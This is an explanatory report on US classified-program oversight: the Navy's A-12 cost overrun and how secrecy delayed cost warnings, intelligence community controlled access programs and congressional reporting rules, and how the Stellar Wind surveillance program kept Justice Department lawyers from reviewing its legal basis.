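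On April 13, Betti called the heads of both companies. Wayne Abba, who worked for Christle at the time and admired Betti, wrote in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that General Dynamics told Betti the overrun might reach $100 million to $300 million, which the companies could absorb. According to the Navy's inquiry, however, the General Dynamics chief told Betti that he still expected to finish within the ceiling, and mentioned the $100 million to $300 million only later, to investigators. McDonnell Douglas also assured Betti that it would stay within the ceiling, although its own estimate, dated eight days earlier, was higher.

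Betti wrote to Cheney on April 17 and reported the companies' views. He said the A-12 was the only one of the four aircraft with a cost or schedule risk, but he left out his own staff's $1 billion figure. On April 26, Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that the contractors would finish development within the ceiling. He also cut the planned Navy purchase from 858 aircraft to 620.

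The contractors may have admitted the problem the day before he testified. On May 10, Elberfeld told his superiors that the contractors had acknowledged on April 25 that they were "at or over ceiling." But he told investigators in writing that the contractors did not acknowledge a strong likelihood of exceeding the ceiling until May 4.

News of the A-12's problems stayed inside the Navy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Rear Admiral John Calvert, who oversaw the program, would not take the problem to Gerald Cann, the Navy's acquisition chief, without a solution, in case Cann imposed one that Calvert disliked. Elberfeld did not mention the problem at a meeting with Cann about buying the first production aircraft. On May 31, the Navy ordered six of them for about $1.2 billion, although GAO found that the Navy's program managers were by then officially reporting a cost above the ceiling.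 On June 1, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would slip, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would miss some of its performance requirements.

In November 1990, the Navy's inquiry, led by its deputy general counsel, Chester Paul Beach, cleared Cann and the Navy Secretary, Lawrence Garrett, of knowing about or having reason to expect large further overruns or delays. This finding is hard to reconcile with two facts the inspector general recorded. Garrett had disagreed with the Comptroller's warning of a $500 million overrun, so he presumably knew of it. Christle had presented his $1 billion projection at a meeting with Cann on April 18, although only as an example of a forecasting technique. The inspector general nevertheless considered the Navy's report accurate.

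Garrett censured and reassigned two officers and requested the early retirement of a third. Betti resigned in December, days after Garrett and the inspector general testified at a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Navy's A-12 aircraft program* (1991). On January 5, 1991, Garrett argued for a bailout, but Cheney refused. Two days later the Navy terminated the contract for default, blaming the contractors' failure to perform. A Pentagon spokesman called it the department's biggest cancellation ever, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Cancels Contract for Attack Planes* (1991). The Navy had paid the contractors almost $2.7 billion and had no aircraft, though it had enough test results and design data to fill about 125 file-cabinet drawers.

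### Which failures came from secrecy

The clearest effect of the access limits was that Christle did not see the cost reports until more than two years after the Navy signed the contract. He told the inspector general that the signs of trouble were easy to see. Abba wrote that the program's classification had denied his office its routine oversight. The contractors' reports were already in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and when Yockey asked, Christle's colleague got access the same day, so no technical obstacle explains the wait.

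Because the program had kept Christle out, he also had less credibility when his estimate mattered. Navy officials found his briefing "compelling", but they pointed out that he had only just gained access and lacked detailed knowledge of the program. Betti's "new kid" remark was the same objection.

Secrecy also interfered with more routine checks:

- Independent cost estimators visited General Dynamics in January 1990 and had to hand their notes to the company for a security review. One set disappeared. The company then decided that the missing notes had contained nothing classified. The inspector general thought the procedure followed the rules but objected to a contractor controlling the notes of the officials who were checking it.
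- The Navy program office omitted a standard oversight report because the software for producing it ran on a computer in an uncleared private facility, Aviation Week (1990) reported.
- Staff working for Cheney and Garrett could not get into the program, and officials passed on information orally when they would normally have written it down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Earlier access might not have saved the A-12, since Garrett and Betti had already rejected the Comptroller's warning in 1989. But Christle, who had experience with other aircraft contracts, would have been a second critic within the Pentagon. He would have had several months to argue his case, instead of the about four weeks he had in 1990 before Cheney testified.

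### Which failures open programs share

Many of the people who failed to act had all the access they needed. Defense Contract Audit Agency staff and government contracting officers worked on the A-12 at both plants but did not check the companies' payment claims against physical progress. When the agency did audit the claims, it found that the government had overpaid by $227 million, which the Navy said it later recovered. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (1992) found that contracting officers on various other contracts also did not routinely use the most timely signs of an overrun. This suggests that the Navy would have had the same problem without special access rules.

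The fixed price gave the companies a reason to hide bad news. They relied on monthly payments covering 80 percent of their costs, and admitting an overrun above the ceiling would reduce those payments. When officials finally adjusted for the overrun in September 1990, the payments fell by about a tenth. The contractors earned the remaining 20 percent when the Navy accepted design and management reviews, and the six it accepted were worth $1.33 billion. In December 1989 the Navy accepted the second phase of the main design review although the contractors had not finished the work, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992).

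Optimism and career pressure also played a part. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the Navy's inquiry concluded that government and company managers lacked objectivity and disregarded the financial analysts who raised the problem. Elberfeld replaced his analyst's estimate with one that assumed the contractors would improve. Calvert seems to have worried about losing control of the solution. Both men could have done this without a SAP, but having fewer outside readers made them less likely to be caught.

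Beach concluded overall that the existing controls could have revealed the problem if people had operated them properly. The evidence supports this for the auditors and the program office, but less so for Christle, because the control he represented was not in use until March 1990. Abba wrote that Christle's office had frequently identified cost problems before the military services did. Secrecy probably delayed the most effective outside warning, but the Navy and the contractors had enough information to act without it.

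### What Congress could have known

The SAP reporting law, 10 U.S.C. § 119, took effect in December 1987, weeks before the Navy signed the contract. Congress knew about the A-12 and had provided $6.74 billion for it through fiscal year 1991, according to *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (Math and Hathaway 1991). But requiring the Pentagon to report a cost estimate does little good if senior officials have accepted the wrong one. Knowing about Christle's dissent would have helped Congress more than another copy of the Navy's estimate.

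A later sign of trouble came from the companies' financial filings. General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the program for the second quarter of 1990, while McDonnell Douglas reported none, although the two had agreed to split profits and losses equally. McDonnell Douglas had counted on future savings and on money from claims it had not yet submitted. In October, Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, cited published reports of the mismatch when he asked for an audit.

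In December 1990, GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense update the A-12's cost estimates and periodically give Congress the latest figures. The Pentagon only partly agreed, saying that Congress could already get current data from regular acquisition reports and the budget. A Los Angeles Times (1990) editorial argued that Cheney's subordinates had deliberately deceived him and that he had then unknowingly misled Congress. The evidence against Calvert supports part of that charge. However, the inspector general found no sign that anyone in the Office of the Secretary of Defense had intentionally suppressed Christle's estimate, and Cheney had heard it.

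Access disputes continued after the program ended. The Navy demanded $1.35 billion back for unfinished work, then agreed to let the companies defer repayment until the courts ruled. When GAO's auditors tried to check the reasons for the deferral, the Pentagon gave them only restricted access to its analysis. President George H. W. Bush later used executive privilege to withhold a memo about the deal from a House inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Withholds Defense Memo From Congress* (1991).

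### The lawsuit

The contractors sued in June 1991, asking the court to rule that the Navy had ended the contract for its own convenience. That ruling would have made the government responsible for most of their costs. They argued in part that the government had "superior knowledge" from earlier stealth aircraft that was vital to building the A-12, and that it had not shared this knowledge with them.

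The contractors also argued that Cheney, rather than the Navy's contracting officer, had decided to terminate the contract for default. The inspector general's office had reported that Cheney made the decision, but in March 1991 it corrected the report to say that he had refused a bailout and the Navy had then terminated the contract. The trial judge at first ruled for the contractors. An appeals court reversed him in 1999, and after another trial in 2001 he found for the government. Abba testified for the government in that trial.

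The court could not fully test the claim of superior knowledge because the government invoked the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The judge stopped the contractors from pursuing the issue. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the government could not collect on its claim of default, because secrecy had prevented the contractors from presenting a plausible defense. The Court left both sides where they had been when the suit began, so the companies could keep the $1.35 billion but could not recover their other costs.

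This was a fairly even result for a dispute that no court could decide, but it gives the government less reason to share what it knows. A contractor on a stealth program may have a good complaint about withheld information and still be unable to win damages. The parties settled in January 2014. General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, gave the Navy about $400 million in aircraft and shipbuilding credits.

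### What changed afterwards

Most of the reforms dealt with contract management. The Defense Contract Audit Agency began identifying high-risk contracts for payment reviews, strengthened its training, and moved its audit managers at the two plants to other posts. The agency responsible for contract administration drafted rules for plant offices to send information directly to senior acquisition officials as well as program managers. Beach also recommended that program managers justify their cost estimates and give best and worst cases for their five biggest challenges, and that their superiors add their own assessments.

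Abba wrote that top managers became much more familiar with cost performance data after the A-12, and that by April 2000 the combined overrun on the Pentagon's 115 largest contracts was only 5.5 percent. He did not separate secret programs from open ones, so the figure doesn't show whether cost control improved inside SAPs.

Changes to secrecy rules are harder to trace. The Navy's inquiry recommended fixing any oversight gaps caused by security requirements, and the inspector general urged Cheney to address the oversight of SAPs in general. In 2024 the Pentagon dropped a need-to-know rule for oversight staff that would have helped Christle. Without it, a cost analyst in his position may again have to wait for someone like Yockey to ask.

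## How do the intelligence agencies run and check their own compartments?

The A-12 program, which the cost analysts couldn't get into, had a single chain of command that ended with the Secretary of Defense. The arrangement for intelligence compartments is more awkward, because the Director of National Intelligence approves them but does not command most of the agencies that hold the secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022) lists 18 organizations in the intelligence community, nine of which belong to the Pentagon.

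### Control systems, SCI and CAPs

Intelligence agencies sort their most sensitive material into control systems, some of which have public names. Special Intelligence (SI) covers intercepted communications, Talent Keyhole (TK) covers satellite and aerial reconnaissance, and the Human Intelligence Control System (HCS) covers human sources. A control system can contain compartments, which can contain sub-compartments. On a document marked Top Secret, SI and NOFORN, "Top Secret" is the classification level, "SI" is the control system, and "NOFORN" is an instruction not to share the document with foreigners.

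Controlled access programs (CAPs) include the systems that protect sensitive compartmented information (SCI), though people often treat the two as separate. Under the Director's rules, SI, TK and HCS are CAPs, and so is every compartment and sub-compartment beneath them. Some other CAPs do not protect SCI. A great many analysts have access to SI, so the label "CAP" is a poor guide to how few people know a particular secret.

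CAPs rest on the same section of the Obama administration's order as Pentagon SAPs, and differ mainly in subject and in who controls them.

### Who can create one

The Director's office (ODNI) sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 906. The current version, ODNI's *Controlled Access Programs*, replaced one signed in October 2015. It cites a February 2022 memo, so it must be later than that. The 2015 version is still easy to find, and the Congressional Research Service's April 2022 briefing describes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists only the 2015 version, though it has entries as recent as March 2025.

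The 2015 rules let the Director of National Intelligence delegate power to the agencies, whose program managers could then create compartments and sub-compartments inside an established control system. Now only the Director or the principal deputy can establish, modify or terminate a controlled access program (CAP) at any level. The Pentagon's 2024 reform also took this power from the military services, but it let the director of the Pentagon-wide Special Access Program Central Office (SAPCO) approve many of the lower tiers. The intelligence agencies' rule is formally stricter, but the two officials will have little time to examine each sub-compartment.

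Suppose the CIA recruits an officer in a foreign navy who reports where his country's submarines have been, and it wants a new compartment for his reports. It must send ODNI a justification that meets the usual test for a SAP and shows why the reports need extra vetting, a nondisclosure agreement and an access list. Officials must also have considered other ways to limit access, though the condition as drafted requires no more than that.

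They must also consider whether keeping people out of the compartment would harm planning or operations. Excluding the US Navy, for example, could prevent it from using the officer's reports to check whether its wake sensor had found the right submarines.

The CIA could ask for an unacknowledged CAP only if a statute required one or if knowing that the program exists would reveal some of what it protects. The Pentagon's list of what a SAP's sponsor must submit does not include this test. The CIA might struggle to meet the test, since an acknowledged compartment with a meaningless name need not reveal that a foreign officer is providing information.

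### The registry and the annual review

ODNI's Controlled Access Program Central Office (CAPCO) keeps a registry of every control system, compartment and sub-compartment. It manages their names, looks for conflicts with other programs, and coordinates briefings to Congress and requests from the Information Security Oversight Office. A separate database, Scattered Castles, records who has access to each controlled access program (CAP). The Director or principal deputy can exempt a CAP from that database but must review the exemption every year.

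The default rules on access are looser than the Pentagon's. Cleared people with a justified need to know should generally be eligible for a CAP, without having to show that they would help run or oversee it. An agency needs approval from the Director or principal deputy to limit how many people have access or to reserve it for particular people or positions. Information in a CAP should also normally be "discoverable", meaning that other intelligence officers can find out that it exists and ask for it. The CIA would probably seek an exemption for a fragile source like the naval officer.

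Agencies must consider at least every quarter whether each CAP should continue, and must justify each one to ODNI every year. The Senior Review Group, made up of agency and ODNI officials, reviews the CAPs and makes recommendations to an Oversight Committee of agency deputies. The Director or principal deputy then decides whether to revalidate each CAP. If neither does, the CAP ends, and its information must be removed from the compartment or moved into another valid one. The Pentagon's instruction provides for projects awaiting a decision to end automatically, but not established SAPs.

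The reviewers are not very independent. The agencies that own the compartments supply the Oversight Committee's members, and the principal deputy or a designee chairs it. The principal deputy can therefore lead the committee that makes a recommendation and then approve that recommendation. The directive does not require seats for lawyers, cost analysts or inspectors general, although the Director could add them to the review group. The chair can deny committee members access to a CAP.

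### What the intelligence committees hear

Congress passed a reporting law for controlled access programs (CAPs) in March 2022, as part of that year's intelligence authorization act. The law is now section 3091a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to brief the two intelligence committees, the two appropriations committees and the four party leaders on each CAP at least twice a year, and whenever one of those committees or leaders asks. The law does not require briefings for the armed services committees.

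An agency head must also notify them before establishing a CAP, compartment or sub-compartment. That wording avoids the uncertainty in section 119 about whether a new SAP sub-compartment needs its own notice. However, the CAP law has no 30-day wait, so the CIA could notify Congress and open the compartment on the same day. The law also differs slightly from the current directive, because it requires the agency head to give notice, while only the Director or principal deputy can now create the compartment.

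In December 2024, Congress barred agencies from spending National Intelligence Program money on a CAP until they had given this notice. The ban covers only CAPs, compartments and sub-compartments established since then, and it would not stop a compartment funded entirely from the Pentagon's separate military intelligence budget.

Each agency must report every year on its active and ended compartments. The Director must certify whether each one is justified, give the reasons, name a control officer and describe the protection it needs. Unlike the Pentagon's SAP reports, these annual reports do not have to include costs, although the 2022 act required a one-time baseline report with each program's annual funding, according to the Congressional Research Service. After that, a committee that wanted to follow the cost of the CIA's compartment would have to find it in the classified budget.

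The CAP law has no waiver, and an unacknowledged CAP must be reported to the same committees as any other. This makes the law stronger than section 119 for ordinary committee members. Its weakness is that it defines a CAP as a program created or managed under Directive 906 or its successor. The Director writes that directive, which lets the Director approve restrictions "outside of CAPs". The law doesn't clearly require anyone to report those restrictions, and section 3348, the SAP law for other departments, excludes the intelligence agencies.

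The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, section 3091, partly fills this gap with a broader duty. The President must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and must promptly report illegal activities and any corrective action. This duty applies whether or not a compartment exists, but it does not require the committees to approve an activity before it starts.

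Section 3092 gives the Director and agency heads a similar duty for all intelligence activities except covert action. They must also give the committees any material they request, including the legal basis for an activity. Both duties apply only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters.

"Due regard" is better read as affecting how carefully an agency tells the committees, and perhaps how many people hear at first. Treating it as permission to leave things out is hard to defend because, under Section 3091, nothing in the chapter authorizes withholding information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. In practice, an agency that reads the phrase that broadly mostly risks an argument with the committees over its next budget.

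### Why the Gang of Eight is different

Section 3093 sets separate rules for covert action, which is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. The President must approve the operation in a written "finding" and normally report it to both intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests, the President may tell only the Gang of Eight (the four party leaders in Congress and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees) and any other congressional leaders he chooses to include.

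People sometimes confuse this with a waived SAP, partly because both are said to involve eight members of Congress.

| | Unacknowledged CAP | Waived SAP | Covert action limited to the Gang of Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Director of National Intelligence or principal deputy | Secretary of Defense | President |
| **Test** | Knowing that it exists would reveal something it protects | Normal reporting would adversely affect national security | Extraordinary circumstances affect vital US interests |
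| **Who must be told in Congress** | Intelligence and appropriations committees, and the party leaders | Chairs and ranking members of the defense committees | Party leaders, and chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees |
| **Later check** | Agency justifies the status every year | Pentagon reviews the status every year | President opens the finding to the full committees or gives new reasons within 180 days |

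When the President limits a finding to the Gang of Eight, the other members of the intelligence committees must still learn that it exists and receive a general description. Ordinary members of the defense committees may hear nothing about a waived SAP. The Gang of Eight and the defense committee leaders briefed on waived SAPs could each know only part of the same operation. If the CIA used a device from a waived Navy SAP in a covert action, the Speaker would have a right to hear about the operation but not the Navy program, while the chair of the House Armed Services Committee would have a right to hear about the program but not the operation.

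Directive 906 excludes covert action programs under the National Security Council, so the CAP reporting law does not cover them. Section 3093 lets the president limit notice to the Gang of Eight, but only for covert action. George W. Bush's administration nonetheless largely confined briefings on its Stellar Wind surveillance program to the same group.

### Sharing a compartment with the Pentagon

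Suppose the Navy wants the foreign officer's reports for its wake sensor team. The CIA's compartment remains a CAP, so the physicist working on the sensor needs separate access to it. Only the Director or principal deputy can approve weaker protection for the compartment, even in a Navy laboratory. Scattered Castles would record her access to the CAP, and the Pentagon's repository would record her access to the wake sensor. CAPCO's main contact at the Pentagon would be the under secretary for intelligence and security.

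A written agreement between the agencies becomes important if the Navy wants to give the reports to commanders. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff normally gains authority over access, secure rooms and computers when a secret capability enters joint planning. But for information shared by another agency, the Department of Defense limits that authority to what the agreement allows. The CIA can therefore negotiate terms that still apply when its reports reach a military headquarters.

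The Pentagon's rules apply when an intelligence agency wants access to a military program. If CIA analysts wanted the wake sensor's data, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense would normally have to approve the disclosure. The Navy's SAPCO would then coordinate an agreement, which the SAP Senior Working Group would review. Officials can also set up a portfolio that gives one team access to several related programs. The principal deputy approves joint portfolios for the intelligence agencies.

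Only the President is in charge of the whole arrangement. The CIA answers to the Director of National Intelligence for the compartment, and the Navy answers to the Secretary of Defense for the sensor. If a Navy employee exposed the foreign officer, the agreement might specify who had to investigate, but outsiders would probably not see its terms.

When an agency moves a capability from a CAP to a SAP, the intelligence committees may lose access to it, because they can't see every SAP. Since December 2024, the agency has had to notify the recipients specified in the CAP law before the move, which would give the committees a chance to object.

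There are two exceptions, one for an urgent counterintelligence problem and the other for moves needed to maintain access during a reorganization. The law does not expressly require notice afterwards in either case. The annual report would show that a compartment had ended, but if only one capability had moved out, the compartment would still be listed. The reorganization exception could be easy to invoke while ODNI itself is being cut.

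### What the Director can compel

The Director can demand a justification for CIA and NSA compartments, set their minimum and maximum protections, refuse limits on access, and end a CAP. The Director has no such power over the Pentagon's SAPs. The NSA is subject to both systems because it belongs to the Pentagon but needs the Director's approval for its CAPs. It can take part in SAPs that the Director did not approve and cannot end.

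Enforcement is weaker than the list of powers suggests. Directive 906 says that new CAPs not submitted and approved will be terminated, but CAPCO can't terminate a compartment it doesn't know about, and the directive gives it no inspectors to search for unregistered ones. Live programs are also hard to end. A Director who refused to revalidate the CIA's compartment might put the foreign officer at greater risk, so the power to end compartments is probably most useful against old ones that nobody needs.

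Outside evidence on how well the reviews work is limited. GAO's 1993 comparison of access denials favors the intelligence rules, but it is old and covers only personnel decisions. According to Congress.wiki, a Senate version of the 2026 intelligence bill included a review by inspectors general of reforms to both SAPs and CAPs. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, describes this as a joint review due within 180 days. The intelligence division of the final law has no section with the review's title.

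The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) changed the Director's responsibilities and authorities and ordered a staffing plan for ODNI. It also modified or repealed some intelligence reporting requirements, so the details of CAP reporting may have changed. Another section gave the Director 180 days to plan a shared system for tracking the accreditation of secure rooms for SCI, which suggests that the Director could not already see every agency's records in one place.

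ODNI shrank from about 2,000 employees at the start of Donald Trump's second term to little more than half that by the summer of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no national security experience, became acting Director in June. He would normally have held the office's powers, including the power to create or end any CAP. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reported that his first cuts removed 51 people, 45 of whom went back to their home agencies.

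By November, the new Director, Jay Clayton, was asking some former staff to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), which relayed an NBC News report. None of these accounts mentions CAPCO, so the effect on CAP reviews is unknown. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argues that ODNI has grown far beyond its original purpose. A registry may not need a large staff, but questioning an agency's reasons for keeping a compartment takes more people and expertise. Much of ODNI's workforce is on loan from the agencies it oversees, so a reviewer who challenges the CIA may later have to return to work there.

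The office also depends on cooperation that it can't always enforce. In June 2026, Reuters' *U.S. intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* reported that the CIA had stopped contributing to some assessments by the National Intelligence Council, ODNI's senior analytical group, during a dispute between the two agencies. The dispute was not about CAPs, but if the CIA can refuse to help with analysis that the Director's office produces, CAPCO's staff may find it hard to get details of a compartment that the CIA doesn't want to discuss.

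## How did Stellar Wind keep government lawyers out?

Stellar Wind was the cover name of a compartment that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, opened in October 2001. There was no Director of National Intelligence yet to approve it, and the White House decided which outsiders could know about it. For more than a year and a half, only one lawyer had access in the Justice Department office that normally judges whether presidential orders are legal.

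The program began on October 4, 2001, when President George W. Bush signed an order drafted by David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer. It let the NSA intercept telephone calls and Internet messages in the United States without a court order if there was probable cause to believe that one party was involved in international terrorism. It also let the NSA collect metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required a special court to approve such surveillance. Bush claimed authority as commander in chief and under Congress's resolution authorizing military force after the September 11 attacks. He signed 43 of these orders by December 2006, according to the declassified review by the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009).

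Congress had ordered that review in 2008. At first the public got only a short version, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI. In June 2013, newspapers published a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, available as the ACLU's *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013). The government declassified the program's existence that December and released redacted copies of the full reports in April 2015, according to an official statement reprinted by The Black Vault. After The New York Times sued, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016) restored text on eleven more pages.

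### The access list

Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel and later Attorney General, told investigators that Bush wanted a "close hold" on the program. Bush personally decided whether to admit anyone who was not helping to run it. The NSA could clear operational staff at its own headquarters, the CIA and the FBI. But its director, Michael Hayden, needed White House approval to admit members of Congress, judges, the phone and Internet companies' outside lawyers, and the agency's own inspector general, according to the leaked draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009).

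The draft gives the number of people who had gained access by January 17, 2007:

| Group | People with access |
|---|---|
| NSA | 1,936 |
| FBI | 467 |
| CIA | 460 |
| Rest of the Justice Department | 64 |
| Congress, including staff | 60 |
| White House | 14 |
| Surveillance court | 14 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 13 |
| Rest of the Pentagon | 5 |
| **Total** | **3,033** |

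The order in which people gained access matters more than the totals. This table combines dates from the joint reports, the NSA draft and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

| Date | Who | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2001 | FBI Director Robert Mueller | Read in, days before the program formally began |
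| October 4, 2001 | Attorney General John Ashcroft | Read in, and approved the first order the same day |
| October 4, 2001 | NSA general counsel | Read in; a later request to see the Justice Department's opinion failed |
| October 2001 | John Yoo, Justice Department lawyer | Read in; wrote the first legal opinions |
| October 11, 2001 | Two more senior NSA lawyers | Read in |
| October 25, 2001 | The four leaders of the intelligence committees | First briefing |
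| January 11, 2002 | James Baker, head of the Justice Department office that dealt with the surveillance court | Read in after he came upon "strange, unattributed" language |
| January 31, 2002 | Royce Lamberth, the court's presiding judge | Briefed, but not asked to approve the program |
| May 17, 2002 | Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, his successor | Briefed on the same terms |
| By June 2002 | Senators Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens | Read in |
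| August 2002 | NSA inspector general | Read in, after ten months of operations |
| 2001–2003 | Larry Thompson, Deputy Attorney General, and Ashcroft's chief of staff | Refused, although Ashcroft asked |
| 2001–2003 | Jay Bybee, Yoo's boss | Never read in |
| May 2003 | Patrick Philbin, Justice Department lawyer | Read in when Yoo left |
| After October 6, 2003 | Jack Goldsmith, Bybee's successor | Read in after Philbin argued for it |
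| Late January 2004 | James Comey, Thompson's successor | Read in, the first Deputy Attorney General to gain access |
| March 10, 2004 | Solicitor General Ted Olson | Read in during the dispute over the program's legality |
| Mid-2004 | First Justice Department lawyers with terrorism prosecution duties | Read in |
| January 2006 | The court's other judges | Read in, after newspapers had revealed part of the program |

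More than 500 people had access to Stellar Wind by June 2002, but only three of them (Ashcroft, Yoo and Baker) worked for the Justice Department outside the FBI. The NSA needed analysts and engineers to run the program, but adding a few Justice Department lawyers would hardly have made the list longer.

In September and October 2002, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, NSA staff discussed the program with lawyers for two Internet companies whose help the agency wanted. One company wanted a letter from the Attorney General certifying that the program was legal, and it eventually refused to take part because it was worried about liability. But Bybee, who ran the office responsible for the government's own legal opinion, knew nothing about the program at the time. He learned of Yoo's work on it from news reports.

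### What Yoo wrote, and what he left out

The Office of Legal Counsel writes opinions for the Attorney General and the White House. Yoo was one of its deputies, though not the principal one. Bybee, who had given him the office's national security work, told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that Yoo was "very well connected" with White House officials and became their "guy" on national security. Neither Bybee nor Gonzales could explain how Yoo had come to work on Stellar Wind, and Yoo, Ashcroft and Addington declined or did not respond to interview requests.

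Ashcroft approved the first order before anyone had written an opinion on the program. Yoo had written memos on September 17 and October 4 about a "hypothetical" surveillance program, but Gonzales later said he did not think they fully addressed the real one. Yoo's first opinion on Stellar Wind itself is dated November 2, the day Bush renewed the order. In it, he conceded that secrecy and lack of time had prevented the office's usual editing and review. In October 2002, he wrote another opinion at Ashcroft's request. He had much more time, but he repeated his basic analysis, and nobody else in his office could check it.

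He wrote that a law limiting the President's power to conduct national security searches would raise grave constitutional problems, so lawyers should not read a law that way unless Congress had clearly stated that it wanted the limit. He claimed that FISA contained no such statement.

FISA lets the President conduct electronic surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. Goldsmith and Philbin thought this provision went against Yoo's reading of FISA, because it showed that Congress had considered war and set a limit. Yoo mentioned neither the provision nor *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's wartime seizure of steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

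Yoo could have tried to answer both objections, perhaps by arguing that the 15-day provision was itself unconstitutional or that it covered only a formally declared war. But readers of his opinion could not weigh such arguments, because it gave no sign of the problem. In January 2009, at the end of Bush's presidency, a senior Justice Department lawyer wrote that one of Yoo's related claims, that FISA did not apply to the President's wartime powers, was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

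Yoo's opinions also did not accurately describe some of the activities that Bush had authorized, according to the Inspectors General of the five agencies. So even if his view of presidential power was right, he had not judged the legality of everything the NSA was doing. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had approved the orders under a "misimpression" of those activities until Philbin and Goldsmith corrected him.

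### Why a second reader might have noticed

The Office of Legal Counsel normally puts its opinions through rigorous peer review. A colleague would probably have noticed that the wartime provision was missing, because it is in the statute Yoo was interpreting. An expert would also have looked for *Youngstown*, a leading case on the division of power between presidents and Congress.

Philbin's experience suggests that this would have worked. By November 2001 he was a deputy in the same office as Yoo, but he did not gain access to Stellar Wind until Yoo left in May 2003. By August he was raising concerns with Ashcroft. However, he was not under the pressure that Yoo had faced in the weeks after the attacks. A colleague in October 2001 might have noticed the omissions and still agreed with Yoo's conclusion, and Bybee has described Yoo as "articulate and brilliant".

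Peer review in the same office would have been less likely to catch the factual error. The NSA's lawyers were best able to spot it because they knew what the agency collected, but they were not allowed to read the opinion. When Robert Deitz, the NSA's general counsel, asked for it, Addington refused and read him a few paragraphs over a classified telephone line. In December 2003, the NSA's inspector general and deputy general counsel also asked for it. Addington unexpectedly came to the meeting and told them the request would have to come from Hayden. Hayden told investigators that he never asked for the opinion or read it.

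The NSA officials said they had managed without being told the legal theory behind the program. Their general counsel told Hayden on October 5, 2001, one day after learning of the program, that he thought it was legal, and the two other lawyers agreed soon afterwards. None of the three lawyers formally recorded their reasoning. The inspector general accepted that he could still do his job, but told investigators it was "strange" for the White House to order a legally doubtful program without explaining the theory.

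Secrecy also kept the text of Bush's orders from people who had to follow them. Hayden kept the orders in a safe, and even the official who approved the interception of particular people's communications could not read them. The NSA inspector general found that withholding the text was a primary cause of two early violations of the orders. In March 2003, Hayden began sending program managers letters that explained what each order allowed.

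### The confrontation of March 2004

In December 2003, Goldsmith and Philbin told Addington and Gonzales that the program might not be able to continue in its current form. According to Goldsmith's notes, the White House officials said they would "agree to pull the plug" if the problems were serious enough. At Goldsmith's request, the White House let Comey into the program the next month, and he shared their concerns.

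On March 4, 2004, Comey met Ashcroft, who agreed with him about the potential legal problems. Later that day, Ashcroft was hospitalized with severe pancreatitis. The latest order was due to expire on March 11. On March 5, Goldsmith advised Comey in writing that he could act as Attorney General, and listed Gonzales to receive a copy.

Goldsmith and Philbin went to the White House the next day and told Addington and Gonzales that the NSA had to stop some activities. Addington and Gonzales disagreed. On March 9, Gonzales asked Goldsmith to support a 30-day extension until Ashcroft recovered, and Goldsmith refused. Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives, but Comey would not approve the order unless the White House changed it.

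On the afternoon of March 10, Cheney and other officials briefed the party leaders and the heads of the intelligence committees. They did not invite anyone from the Justice Department. That evening Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the new order to Ashcroft's hospital room. Comey had heard they were coming and got there first, with Goldsmith and Philbin. Ashcroft repeated the legal objections, then told Gonzales and Card that he was not the Attorney General and pointed to Comey. The two men left after about five minutes.

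Bush signed the order the next morning, and Gonzales, rather than the Attorney General, certified its legality. In the new text, Bush claimed that his powers as commander in chief overrode any conflicting law, including FISA, and that the Attorney General had approved the same activities in the past. Ashcroft later complained that the claim of past approval was "inappropriate", and the White House dropped it from later orders.

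Card told Mueller that he and Gonzales had not known Comey was acting Attorney General when they went to the hospital. This is hard to reconcile with the copy of Goldsmith's memo addressed to Gonzales, though Gonzales may not have read it. Both men had also attended meetings about Comey's objections the day before the visit.

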